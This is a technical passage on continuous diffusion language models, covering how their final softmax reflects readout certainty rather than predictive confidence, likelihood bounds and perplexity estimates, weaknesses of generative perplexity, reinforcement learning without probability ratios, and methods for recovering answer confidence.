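How fast confidence rises during a run also depends on the schedule. Dieleman explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that, with high-dimensional embeddings, only a small range of noise levels leaves a token's identity partly uncertain. With less noise the token is obvious, and with more noise almost nothing of it is left. CDCD therefore adapts its schedule during training until the entropy of its predictions falls by about the same amount at every step. A confidence of 70% in the middle of such a run reflects how far the run has progressed more than it reflects the prompt.

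Late in a run, the softmax may also give the wrong probabilities for the current state. In the two-token case at t = 0.9, moving z from −0.02 to +0.02 raises the probability of A from 4% to 98%. Davis and colleagues show that this sensitivity grows without limit as t approaches 1 wherever several tokens remain possible. They also prove that, for equally likely tokens, these undecided states vanish from the training data near the end. In the example, a state near zero at t = 0.9 is nine standard deviations from the centres of both curves. Generation does reach undecided states, and the network then has to extrapolate where a small error flips the token.

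### Per-step, last-step and compressed designs

CDCD, LangFlow and Sigma compute **a softmax at every step**, producing a series of probabilities that starts near predictive confidence and ends near certainty. At t = 0 the vectors are pure noise, so an ideal first softmax would give each position's distribution given the prompt alone (in Sigma, the prompt and the earlier blocks). This gives the confidence people want for a one-token answer, but for the thirtieth word of an essay it averages over every way the essay might have begun and is probably not much better than a table of word frequencies. At later steps the probabilities are conditioned on the current noisy vectors at all positions and, because of self-conditioning, on the model's previous prediction.

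Logs of these probabilities therefore need to include the noise level, because a 95% confidence from LangFlow has no fixed meaning without it.

**A model that applies a softmax only at the last step**, as ELF does, produces only the end of that series. Hu and colleagues train ELF's decoding mode to identify the token behind each corrupted embedding, so the loss never compares the decoder's probabilities with the range of answers that would suit a prompt.

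Du and Ma measured the decoder's certainty by applying it to ELF's prediction at each of 32 denoising steps, for 512 generated texts. The average entropy fell from 6.18 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 480 tokens, to 0.018 nats, equivalent to 1.02 tokens. The decoder's agreement with the final text rose from 1.0% to 99.96%.

Nothing suggests that the text itself is that predictable. GPT-2 Large gives ELF's texts a perplexity of about 25, so a typical token has a probability of roughly 1 in 25 under that model. The two models split text into tokens differently, and GPT-2 is small and old by current standards, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

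The usual temperature control has almost no effect on probabilities this extreme. Du and Ma varied the decoder's temperature from 0.4 to 1.5, a range that would take an autoregressive model's output from repetitive to erratic, and over 99.1% of ELF's tokens stayed the same.

**Compressed designs** put the softmax inside a decoder. CALM's autoencoder is trained for near-perfect reconstruction, so its decoder should assign probabilities close to 1 to the tokens it recovers from any vector it can decode well, even a vector that the generative head had a small chance of drawing. The uncertainty about wording arises earlier, when the head draws the vector.

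Du and Ma tested Cola-DLM, which runs diffusion on vectors from a learned text autoencoder, by giving it the openings of real texts and having it generate the next block. They used 512 texts at each of four guidance strengths. Decoder entropy fell from about 5.7 nats to between 0.15 and 0.49. The generated tokens matched the real continuation at only 0.8% to 4.4% of positions. Du and Ma stress that a continuation can be good without matching the original, so the low match rate doesn't mean that generation failed. But a calibrated autoregressive model with an average entropy of 0.15 nats on real text would predict the next token correctly nearly every time, so Cola-DLM's entropy evidently measures something other than how well the model can predict the real next token.

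CoDAR (Shen et al.) is an intermediate case. It generates the vectors by diffusion and then converts them to text with an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each token from the previous tokens and all the finished vectors. Multiplying the decoder's token probabilities gives p(text | vectors), which looks like the usual autoregressive product but leaves out how probable the vectors were. Changing the decoder's temperature changes the text's fluency and diversity, so the vectors must not fully determine the wording. The token probabilities measure only the choice of wording that the vectors have not already determined.

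### Dieleman's case for continuous uncertainty

Dieleman seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, he lists the ability to represent token-level uncertainty among the main advantages of continuous diffusion, and he regretted that researchers gave it up after 2023.

He is right about what happens during generation. On the path from −0.5 in the two-token example, A and B are equally likely at t = 0.3, and B is twice as likely as A at t = 0.5. A masked model has no such intermediate state. The advantage is larger with many positions, because each vector can carry partial information about its word while its neighbours are still changing, and the network can use this information from all positions at once.

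Some evidence suggests that such states help. Wu and colleagues continued training a pretrained masked diffusion model on partly noisy vectors as well as masked and clean ones. Its texts then resembled human text more closely at every step count from 128 to 1,024, as measured by MAUVE, which compares the distributions of generated and human text. Fine-tuning changed more than the kind of state the model had seen, so the intermediate vectors may not explain all of the improvement.

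The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify when the uncertainty exists. Continuous states hold it during generation, when the network can use it, and this is what Dieleman's claim concerns. The model must resolve it to finish. A person who reads the output sees only the last state, where one answer is nearly certain, and can't tell whether that answer started at 99% or at 40%. Even midway through a run, the uncertainty comes partly from the noise. At t = 0.3 the two curves overlap heavily whether or not the prompt made the answer obvious, and the network can distinguish the two cases only by using the prompt.

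### The rounding bottleneck

Converting vectors to tokens hides the earlier choice and can also introduce errors. Generated vectors rarely coincide with the embedding of any token, so the model has to round them. The simplest method treats each position separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix and picking the token with the largest logit. Shen and colleagues call this step the rounding bottleneck and argue that it is a main reason continuous models fell behind discrete ones.

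Their argument compares the best possible decoder that sees one vector at a time with the best that sees all of them. Let X be the finished vectors and Y the tokens. The difference in expected loss is

Σ H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y | X) = Σ [H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y_i | X)] + [Σ H(Y_i | X) − H(Y | X)]

The first bracket on the right is the locality gap. Suppose a vector lies halfway between "their" and "there", and the next vector clearly decodes to "house". A decoder that uses only the first vector gives each word a probability of 0.5, an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a decoder that uses both vectors picks "their" with zero entropy.

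The second bracket is the total correlation, the dependence that remains among tokens given all the vectors. Suppose the vectors make "San Diego" and "Los Angeles" equally likely for two positions. Each position then has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but so does the pair, so choosing the words separately adds an avoidable 0.69 nats. A decoder can avoid this only by conditioning the second word on the first, which is why CoDAR's decoder is autoregressive.

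ELF's final pass reads every vector, so it can close the locality gap. But it decodes all positions at once, so its only protection against total correlation is to have no uncertainty left about the tokens. Total correlation can't exceed the sum of the entropies at the individual positions. If the decoder's average entropy of 0.018 nats accurately measures the uncertainty the vectors leave, the loss is at most 0.018 nats per token. High readout certainty therefore makes parallel decoding safe. If ELF's last softmax were split between two wordings, decoding each position independently could mix them in one sentence.

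The bottleneck appears serious in practice. Shen and colleagues trained two decoders, a position-by-position linear classifier and an autoregressive decoder, to recover tokens from hidden vectors of various sizes. With 64 numbers per vector, the linear classifier recovered 15.4% of tokens and the autoregressive decoder 84.1%. With 768 numbers, the figures were 29.7% and 91.5%. The comparison slightly favours the autoregressive decoder because it can guess some tokens from the preceding text without reading the vectors, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than 60 points.

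### Replacing ELF's decoder with a single matrix

Du and Ma's results on ELF look very different. They left the trained model unchanged, generated texts with it, and fitted an affine map (one matrix plus a constant) to predict the full decoder's choice of token from the finished vector at each position. On 512 new texts, about 524,000 positions, the map chose the same token as the decoder 97.17% of the time, averaged over three fits.

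The same test on AURORA-LM, whose decoder belongs to a separately trained autoencoder and has six layers that combine information across positions, found 95.74% agreement. For ELF, even choosing the T5 token embedding closest in direction, without any training, matched the full decoder at 93.2% of positions.

These percentages don't contradict those of Shen and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues scored recovery of the true token from their chosen embeddings, while Du and Ma scored agreement with an existing decoder on vectors that ELF's denoising had already moved close to particular tokens. The denoising network has used the context before the readout begins, so a contextual decoder can add little.

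Agreement also depends heavily on the amount of fitting data. On LangFlow, the same kind of map reached 62.62% agreement when Du and Ma fitted it on about 131,000 positions, and 74.15% with eight times as many. In the smaller fit, it was right 99.04% of the time for tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the fitting data, and never for tokens that didn't appear. A poor linear score can therefore come from having too few examples of rare tokens. On CALM, where one vector holds four tokens, agreement was about 43% and still improving when the fitting stopped. The bottleneck seems to depend on the particular representation, and ELF's is easy to read.

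The 2.83% of positions where the simple map and the full decoder disagree still affect the text. Under GPT-2 Large, the simple map's output had a perplexity of about 26.3, compared with 24.7 for the full decoder's. Tokens that appeared fewer than 100 times in the fitting data make up about 2% of the text but about 40% of the disagreements. Agreement was 41.64% for tokens that appeared 1 to 99 times. It was 86.08% for tokens containing digits, which is a weakness in a readout for text with dates and prices.

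### What a small margin does and doesn't find

The natural way to look for doubtful tokens in ELF's output is to check the margin, the difference between the two largest logits at each position. A margin of 8 means the top token is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up. In Du and Ma's test, 94.7% of positions had a margin of at least 8.

A small margin does help show where the readouts disagree. The simple map matched the full decoder 38.13% of the time where the full decoder's margin was below 2, and 99.22% of the time where it was 8 or more. By the reported counts, the low-margin positions make up 1.6% of the text and contain about a third of the disagreements. The simple map's own confidence also helps locate disagreements. In an earlier fit, sending its least confident 5% of positions to the full decoder caught 94.6% of the disagreements and closed most of the gap in perplexity.

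To find out which disagreements matter, Du and Ma took the simple map's output and restored the full decoder's choice at half of the disputed positions in each text. They varied only which half they restored, so every corrected version had the same number of remaining disagreements, and any difference in score had to come from which positions they restored. They used 1,536 new ELF texts and 1,536 from AURORA-LM, and scored them with GPT-2 Large.

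| Corrected first | ELF, perplexity compared with random choice | AURORA-LM, perplexity compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | about 1.0% lower | about 1.1% lower |
| Smallest margin | about 1.8% higher | about 1.3% higher |
| Tokens with digits | no clear difference | no clear difference |

In both models, correcting the lowest-margin disagreements first was worse than choosing at random. A second scoring model, OPT-125M, gave the same ordering. In a follow-up on news summaries, Du and Ma corrected the highest-margin disagreements first. Compared with random correction, this lowered perplexity by about 10% and slightly increased similarity to the reference summaries.

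Where the margin is small, restoring the decoder's choice probably gains little because the decoder gives two tokens nearly equal scores, and either will usually do. A disagreement at a large margin probably means that the simple map has picked the wrong token for a clear vector. The effects are small, and the scores come from other language models or from overlap with a reference, so they don't show which corrections would make a text more accurate. But the results are a reason not to use ELF's low-probability tokens as a list of likely mistakes. For example, a wrong date will have a large margin if the model's vectors encode it clearly.

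Margins carry some information about whole texts. For 128 texts from one ELF setup, statistics from the denoising process explained 6.1% of the variation in log perplexity. Adding each text's 10th-percentile margin raised that to 17.9%, but the average margin added nothing. A text whose lowest margins are unusually small is therefore somewhat more likely to have high perplexity.

Turning this into a rule is harder. Du and Ma set a threshold on 128 texts so that about half would fall below it and trigger a second attempt. In four new batches, between 27% and 65% of texts did so. Using the same computation for a single longer run gave a lower average perplexity (20.4 against 21.8), although perplexity was lower in only two of the four batches. Part of the difficulty is that margins have no natural unit, since doubling all the logits doubles every margin without changing any token.

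A large margin also doesn't guarantee that a token is stable. When Du and Ma added random noise as large as the typical spread of the finished vectors, about 98% of tokens stayed the same in the smallest ELF model and over 99% in the medium one. But when they shifted the medium model's vectors by a comparable amount along the direction in which the vectors vary most, only 1.5% of tokens stayed the same. That direction separated punctuation from other tokens.

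A token also depends on vectors other than its own. In each of 384 texts, Du and Ma held eight vectors fixed and altered the others by mixing in vectors from elsewhere. With moderate mixing, the full decoder's output changed at 1.07% of the fixed positions in the small ELF model, 2.44% in the medium one and 2.25% in a distilled one. The simple map's output changed at none of them, because it processes each vector separately. ELF's token probabilities are therefore conditioned on all the finished vectors together.

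Du and Ma tried treating confident positions as finished while the rest of the text was still changing. On 128 texts, they froze each vector as soon as its margin exceeded 8. This froze 91.9% of positions, but perplexity rose from 23.8 to 38.7, and only 28.9% of the tokens matched those of the ordinary run.

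## How can one tell how probable a text is under a continuous model?

The last softmax of a continuous model measures only readout certainty, which is close to 1 for almost any text the model writes. A text's likelihood, meaning its probability given only the prompt, is the share of all possible runs that would produce exactly those tokens. Researchers need likelihoods to compare models and to do most reinforcement learning for language models.

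### A product in one case, an integral in the other

Suppose an autoregressive model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The text's probability is their product, 0.01. Perplexity is a per-token version of this measure, calculated as e raised to the average of −log p. Here it is 4.6, equivalent to choosing evenly among 4.6 tokens each time. Scoring an existing text this way takes one pass of the network. A model with lower perplexity on human text it hasn't seen fits that text better.

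In the two-token example, a single boundary separated the starting noise values that led to B from those that led to A. ELF's starting noise has over 500,000 dimensions, and no simple formula describes the region that leads to a given text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write the likelihood as

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

where z is the finished set of vectors, p(z) is the density with which the model produces it, and p(x | z) is the readout. The readout is easy to compute for any one z. The density is hard if the sampler adds noise at each step, because many paths can end at the same z. A deterministic sampler makes the density computable, but the integral remains, since a whole region of vectors rounds to the same tokens. Discrete diffusion models have a similar problem, because they would have to sum over every sequence of intermediate texts that ends in x.

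Counting how often the model produces a text can be used to estimate its probability, and so the model's confidence in it, only for short answers. A text of 1,024 tokens with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³³², so the model will not produce it twice in any feasible number of samples.

### The bound in Plaid, RePlaid and Sigma

Plaid avoids the integral by starting from the text and adding noise to its embeddings, which gives a path the model could have followed in reverse to generate the text. Each path's weight is the probability that the model follows it and generates the text, divided by the probability that the noising process produces it. The average weight over paths sampled this way is exactly p(x).

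Plaid averages the logarithms of the weights instead. If two equally common paths have weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the text's probability is 0.4, and −log 0.4 is 0.92 nats. The average of the two negative logarithms is 1.33 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.26. In general, averaging the negative logarithms gives an upper bound on −log p(x). This method is useful because the logarithm turns a product over denoising steps into a sum, which one can estimate from a few randomly chosen noise levels.

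Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, derive the bound for RePlaid, their modernised version of Plaid. Several of them also built Sigma, which uses the same three terms:

−log p(x) ≤ KL(q(z₁ | x) ‖ N(0, I)) + E[−Σ log p(x_l | z₀)] + ½ E[|SNR′(t)| · ‖ê(z_t) − e‖²]

Time runs the other way here than in ELF, with clean text at t = 0 and noise at t = 1.

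- The **prior term** measures how much trace of the text remains at the noisiest level, as the distance between that distribution and the pure noise from which generation starts. It is near zero if the noising is thorough.
- The **reconstruction term** is the cross-entropy of the readout on almost clean vectors. This is the only term that uses the probability of the correct token directly, and it measures readout certainty.
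- The **diffusion term** is the squared distance between the predicted embeddings ê and the true ones e, weighted by how fast the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) changes at that noise level.

The diffusion term can measure probability because each denoising step draws the next state from a Gaussian. The model centres its Gaussian using the predicted embedding, whereas the noising process run in reverse would use the true embedding. Both Gaussians have the same width, so the divergence between them depends only on the squared distance between their centres. For an ideal denoiser, the diffusion term equals the reduction in uncertainty about the text between the noisiest state and the cleanest, which the final softmax does not measure.

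On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, RePlaid's bound gives a perplexity of 22.1, against 23.1 for the masked model MDLM, 24.4 for the original Plaid and 25.2 for Duo. These diffusion figures are all upper bounds, while an autoregressive model of the same size has an exact perplexity of 17.5. From similar measurements at several scales, Yang and colleagues estimate that RePlaid needs 20 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood. MDLM needs 14 times as much, and the factor reported for Plaid is 64. The bound is useful for such comparisons, but they can't include ELF because Hu and colleagues propose no likelihood bound for it.

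### Why the bound gives no token probabilities

The diffusion term is a sum over positions, so each token contributes a share. That share is neither the token's probability given the preceding text nor its probability given the rest of the text, because the network makes each prediction from noisy versions of all the positions, including later ones. Only the total gives a bound on the text's probability.

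Sigma comes a little closer. As Yang and colleagues explain in the Sigma paper, its likelihood factorises exactly across blocks, as an autoregressive model's does across tokens, and the bound applies within each block of 32 tokens:

−log p(x) = Σ_b −log p(block b | earlier blocks) ≤ Σ_b bound_b

If the upper bound on a block's negative log-likelihood is 40 nats, the block's probability, given the earlier text, is at least e⁻⁴⁰. We can't tell from the bound whether the 40 nats come from one wrong date or thirty ordinary words.

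Comparing two versions of a sentence by their bounds is also risky, because the bounds can be loose by different amounts. Suppose the true −log p is 10 nats for the version with "Paris" and 12 for the version with "Lyon". If the upper bounds are too high by 3 nats and 0.5 nats, they are 13 and 12.5, and "Lyon" looks more probable. An upper bound on −log p can prove that a text has at least a certain probability, but it can't prove that the text is improbable, which is what someone looking for doubtful answers would want to know.

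The bound applies only to the model without guidance. Guidance changes which texts are likely, so for Sigma, which relies on guidance, the bound doesn't describe the distribution that users sample from.

### LangFlow's perplexities

Chen and colleagues estimate LangFlow's likelihood from its deterministic path. They add a little noise to the text's embeddings, follow the path back to its starting point and compute the density of that point under the Gaussian. They correct this density for how much the path squeezes or stretches the surrounding space. If it squeezes an interval of starting values to a tenth of its width, the density there rises tenfold. The correction is the integral along the path of the velocity's divergence, which measures local stretching. With the readout's probability included, the result is a bound on the text's likelihood under a version of LangFlow that samples its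 final tokens instead of taking the argmax.

This method gave a perplexity of 24.6 on OpenWebText, level with the best discrete models. Yang and colleagues then found an error in how it handled self-conditioning. The velocity depends on the noisy vector z both directly and through the previous prediction s, which also depends on z. For example, if the velocity is 3z − 2s and s equals z, the true slope is 1, but holding s fixed gives 3. LangFlow's code held s fixed, so it overestimated how much the path squeezed space. This inflated the density and lowered the perplexity.

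| Perplexity estimate on OpenWebText | RePlaid | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic path, previous prediction held fixed | 15.52 | 24.94 |
| Deterministic path, corrected | 23.54 | 33.29 |
| Three-term bound, for a sampler with noise at each step | 22.1 | 32.2 |

The first two rows use 1,024 texts and the last uses the full test set. The uncorrected method gives RePlaid a value below the autoregressive model's 17.5, which is not believable for a model of this kind. Chen and colleagues now list LangFlow's corrected values beside the original one, and the corrected values put LangFlow well behind MDLM and Duo in likelihood. LangFlow beat an autoregressive model on four of seven other text collections, but all seven results still rest on the uncorrected method, so they are weak evidence.

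The corrected estimate is still loose. Averaging 32 path weights before taking the logarithm, instead of using a single weight, lowered LangFlow's perplexity by 4.1 points and RePlaid's by 1.4. LangFlow's drop is about 0.13 nats per token, or more than 130 nats over a text of 1,024 tokens, so the single-path estimate understates the probability of a typical text of that length by a factor of more than 10⁵⁶.

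The second and third rows of the table also describe different distributions. The deterministic and noisy samplers would produce each text with the same probability only if the network were perfect, so a text's likelihood under LangFlow depends on the sampler.

### Scoring CALM with two samples

CALM's generative head can draw vectors but gives no formula for their density, and it has no gradual noising process from which to build a bound. Its training loss is no substitute, because the loss depends on distances in the space its own autoencoder created. Shao and colleagues therefore evaluate it with a version of the Brier score, in which higher is better:

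Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ_x P(x)²

This score equals 1 minus the squared distance between the predicted distribution P and a distribution that puts all the probability on the actual outcome y. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The score is 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if A is correct and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if B is.

The second term stops a model from raising its average score by overstating its confidence. If A is correct 60% of the time, predicting the true probabilities scores 0.52 on average, while predicting A with certainty scores 1 when A is correct and −1 when it isn't, which averages 0.2. If the score were P(y) alone, predicting A with certainty would average 0.6, higher than the 0.52 for predicting the true probabilities.

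Both terms are probabilities of events that one can observe. P(y) is the chance that one sample matches the correct answer, and the sum of squares is the chance that two independent samples match each other. Two samples x₁ and x₂ therefore give an estimate that is right on average:

Brier(P, y) ≈ 1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂]

where each bracket counts 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose A is correct. The two samples are both A with probability 0.36, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They differ with probability 0.48, which gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. They are both B with probability 0.16, which gives −1. The average is 0.36 + 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.68, as before. If B is correct, the same calculation gives 0.16 + 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.28.

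A single pair can only score 1, 0 or −1, so the estimate is informative only when averaged over many positions in many texts. The average measures the model's quality and can't be used to tell how probable a particular text is. BrierLM, the full metric, is the geometric mean of the scores for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, multiplied by 100.

Shao and colleagues compared BrierLM with cross-entropy and found a Pearson correlation of −0.966 and a Spearman rank correlation of −0.991, which are negative because lower cross-entropy is better. They measured this on their autoregressive baselines, across model sizes and training checkpoints, since nobody can compute CALM's cross-entropy. Using BrierLM for CALM is reasonable because, for any kind of model, the expected Brier score is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The two metrics could still diverge for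 CALM, since they differ greatly on rare tokens. Giving the correct token a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a thousand raises its cross-entropy by about 14 nats but changes its Brier score by only about 0.002.

### Generative perplexity and how to game it

When a likelihood is unavailable or hard to compare, researchers usually use generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the model's own texts under a separate language model such as GPT-2 Large. Ordinary perplexity instead measures how well the model itself predicts human text.

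Franca and Tong show what the reversal does. With G for the generator and R for the outside scorer, the logarithm of generative perplexity, summed over a text's tokens, is on average

H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

The second term falls as the generator becomes more like the scorer. The first term is the generator's own entropy, so the score also improves when the generator produces less variety. Suppose the scorer gives two one-token texts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has a generative perplexity of 1.96, while one that always writes the first text has a lower perplexity of 1.67.

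Researchers often report the entropy of the tokens within each text to guard against repetition. To test this measure, Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training. One of them, Periodic-400, cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so it produces the same nonsense every time.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Entropy within each text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
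| Human text (OpenWebText) | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.20 | 0.862 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 5.25 | 0.818 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

Periodic-400 scores better than every trained model except CoBit-M, a continuous model that represents tokens as bits, and it has the highest entropy in the table. GPT-2 probably assigns it high probability because the list repeats within the text. It clearly does poorly on MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts.

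Choosing a better threshold for entropy wouldn't help. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that, for any two scores computed on each text separately, a generator that writes only two distinct texts can achieve the best possible trade-off. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that, when all texts have equal length, a generator that writes at most three distinct texts can exactly match the generative perplexity and entropy of any other generator, however varied its output. Each text is a point in a plane with the two scores as coordinates. A generator's result is a weighted average of such points, and at most three of them are needed to reproduce it.

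Trained models show a milder form of the problem than the impractical generators in these proofs. CoBit-M has the best generative perplexity of the trained models but ranks last among them on six measures of similarity to human text, partly because its texts overlap heavily with one another. As a smaller ELF model takes more steps, its generative perplexity falls below that of human text, but its texts become more repetitive and less like human writing. Sampling settings also affect generative perplexity. With the same weights, LangFlow scored 36.5 with its deterministic sampler and 23.8 with a noisy one at a lower temperature.

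ELF's text does read fluently, though. Nine people compared pairs of 35-word openings and rated ELF-M highest, slightly above real text. They made only 300 comparisons across 13 sources, and openings this short can't show whether a text repeats itself over a thousand tokens. Loss of variety is also less of a problem in Du and Ma's experiments with ELF's readout, because they compared different corrections of the same texts, which left little room for variety to fall.

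In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman calls evaluation a common weakness of papers in this field and warns that generative perplexity favours whatever the scoring model is good at. Franca and Tong recommend combining judgements by a large language model with measures of variety and several comparisons against human text. None of these methods gives a user the model's confidence in a single answer. For example, a fluent false sentence can have a low perplexity under GPT-2 even if the continuous model was unlikely to generate it.

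### Reinforcement learning without probability ratios

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a checker or reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The usual update, the policy gradient, is

∇J = E[R(x) · ∇ log p(x | prompt)]

where R(x) is the reward, so it needs the log-probability of the answer. Popular methods such as PPO and GRPO also use the ratio between the answer's probability under the updated model and under the model that wrote it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, and a typical limit of 1.2 would stop the update from pushing it further. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that these ratios are exact for each token in an autoregressive model and only approximate in a diffusion model.

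The simplest substitute is a likelihood bound. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) uses one with a discrete diffusion model that can edit tokens it has already written. The paper reports that earlier approximations were so noisy and computationally demanding that they limited reinforcement learning to small experiments. Its method computes the bound's contributions for many blocks of text in parallel, which made the calculation orders of magnitude faster and practical for long texts. This addresses speed more than accuracy. The ratio of a text's probabilities under the new and old models is the exponential of the difference between their log-probabilities, so if the bound's looseness changes by one nat between the two models, the ratio is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

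Other methods use the probability of the denoising path instead of the probability of the text. A path's probability is a product over denoising steps, and the reward depends only on where the path ends, so the policy gradient remains valid. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) derives such an update for discrete models. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that the path's probability must include both the choice of which positions to fill and the choice of tokens, and reports that including the choice of positions greatly improves performance.

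In continuous models, each denoising step that adds random noise draws from a bell curve with a known formula, so one can compute the step's probability. *FlowRL* (2026), a survey of diffusion models that choose actions, describes how PPO can use these probabilities. ELF's default sampler has no step probabilities to compare because it draws no random numbers after the start. To use PPO with ELF, developers would have to train with a noisy sampler or use an approximation. *FlowRL* describes one that estimates PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities from the change in the model's training loss.

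Continuous states also allow a training method that needs no probabilities. As its title indicates, *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) sends the reward's gradient back through the generation process, so that training can adjust the path directly. The final argmax blocks this gradient because a small change in a vector usually leaves the token the same, so such a method needs a smooth replacement for the argmax. Distillation should reduce the computation needed, since the gradient would pass through only a few steps.

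## How can confidence be recovered?

The output of ELF's last softmax is almost no use for judging how likely an answer was before the run began. Developers can get a more useful number in four ways, each of which estimates something different.

| Method | What the number estimates | Added cost | Where calibration evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample repeatedly and count agreement | How often the model gives this answer with these sampler settings | One full run per sample | Autoregressive models |
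| Read the softmax partway through a run | A token's probability given a half-denoised state | Nothing if the model computes a softmax at every step, otherwise one extra pass | Nowhere for whole answers |
| Score the text with an autoregressive stream | A token's probability given the preceding text, according to that stream | One pass over the finished text | Autoregressive models |
| Train a confidence output | The chance that a finished answer is correct | Labelled answers and fine-tuning | Autoregressive models |

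### Counting agreement between samples

The simplest method is to run the model n times on the same prompt, with new starting noise each time, and estimate each answer's probability by the share of runs that give it. This works with any of the designs because it needs only the finished text. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, that is about 0.15 with 10 runs and 0.05 with 100. Ten runs are usually enough to distinguish a 60% answer from a 95% one, but not from a 75% one. Even a unanimous result leaves some doubt, because a 75% answer has about a 6% chance of coming up in all ten runs.

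Before counting answers, one has to decide which ones are the same. For maths problems, a program can extract the final number and treat "0.5" and "1/2" as equal. For free text, the usual method, which semantic entropy also uses, is to ask a language model whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Suppose ten runs give "Paris" three times, "It's Paris" twice, "The capital is Paris" once and "Lyon" four times. The first three wordings imply one another, so Paris gets 60%, whereas exact matching would have ranked Lyon first. "A city in France" follows from "Paris" but doesn't imply it, so it forms its own group. A model that groups such answers together will overstate agreement.

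The main drawback is the amount of computation. Park and Cho note in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* that stable estimates often require many compute-intensive generations. Their sampler, developed for autoregressive and masked diffusion models, discourages answers that repeat the meaning of earlier ones, so it needs fewer samples to cover the alternatives. This also distorts how often each meaning appears. The standard correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the steering, but ELF can't provide those probabilities.

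Distillation may help continuous models more. Yang and colleagues report that Sigma's distilled version, using 8 network passes per block of 32 tokens, matches their best 256-step sampler on GSM8K and HumanEval. Ten distilled samples therefore take 80 passes per block, fewer than one run of the original. At the 3B size, they found no loss of diversity from distillation. This matters because counting how often sampled answers agree can't indicate confidence if the model always gives the same answer.

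Sampler settings also change what the count measures. Sigma's good results depend on guidance of strength w and on a score temperature τ, which rescales the denoising direction to sharpen the output. Yang and colleagues show that together these correspond to sampling from a distribution proportional to

(p(text | prompt)^w · p(text)^(1−w))^(1/τ)

Suppose A is 60% likely and B 40% likely with the prompt, and the two are equally likely without it. The odds of A over B are then 1.5 to the power w/τ. With w = 3 and τ = 0.3, the paper's settings for its 32-step sampler, the exponent is 10 and A's share rises to 98%. The formula holds only approximately for real runs, and Sigma's runs still vary enough that the share of MBPP coding problems Sigma-3B solves at least once keeps growing with more attempts. But runs under these settings will probably agree more often than the model's unguided probabilities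 would justify.

Discrete diffusion models have a similar problem. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* argues that filling in the most confident tokens first improves single answers but suppresses exploration, so sampling several answers helps less. Tuning a sampler for the best single answer may therefore make agreement among samples less informative.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between samples is calibrated in autoregressive models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that both this agreement and output probability averaged over the answer's length gave GPT-3 better-calibrated confidence than a supervised baseline built on the older model BERT. If agreement overstates accuracy in a continuous model, developers can correct it with labelled questions. The survey lists histogram binning as one method, which replaces each score with the accuracy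 observed among answers with similar scores.

### Reading the softmax partway through a run

Averaging mid-run probabilities can take less computation than counting finished answers. In the two-token example, A's probability at any fixed noise level averages to 0.6 over all starts, and early in a run it varies much less than the final answer does. At t = 0.3, averaging the softmax over ten runs gives a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.15 for counting ten answers, and the runs don't have to be finished. This works only if the softmax is accurate at that noise level and the answer is a single token. A longer answer requires the joint probability of its tokens, which the separate distributions at each position don't provide.

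Mid-run probabilities can also reveal candidates that seldom reach the finished text. *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) compared word frequencies in ELF's output with those in human text. The largest ELF used common words at almost the human rate, but it used the rarest group of words at only 0.30 times the human rate. Neither more steps nor other sampler settings closed the gap. Some of the missing words are proper names. In summaries, names found neither in the source text nor in a dictionary made up 3.53% of ELF's output, against 0.82% of human summaries. If the correct answer is a rare name, counting ELF's answers will probably understate that name's probability.

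To see where rare words disappear, Yang and Pan added noise to 200 human documents, up to a level that occurs partway through generation. At 4,036 positions that held a rare word, they used ELF's decoder to find the probability of the most likely competing word. They then ran one denoising pass and decoded again. The rare word disappeared in 7% of cases where the competitor's probability was in the lowest tenth, and in 92% of cases where it was in the highest tenth.

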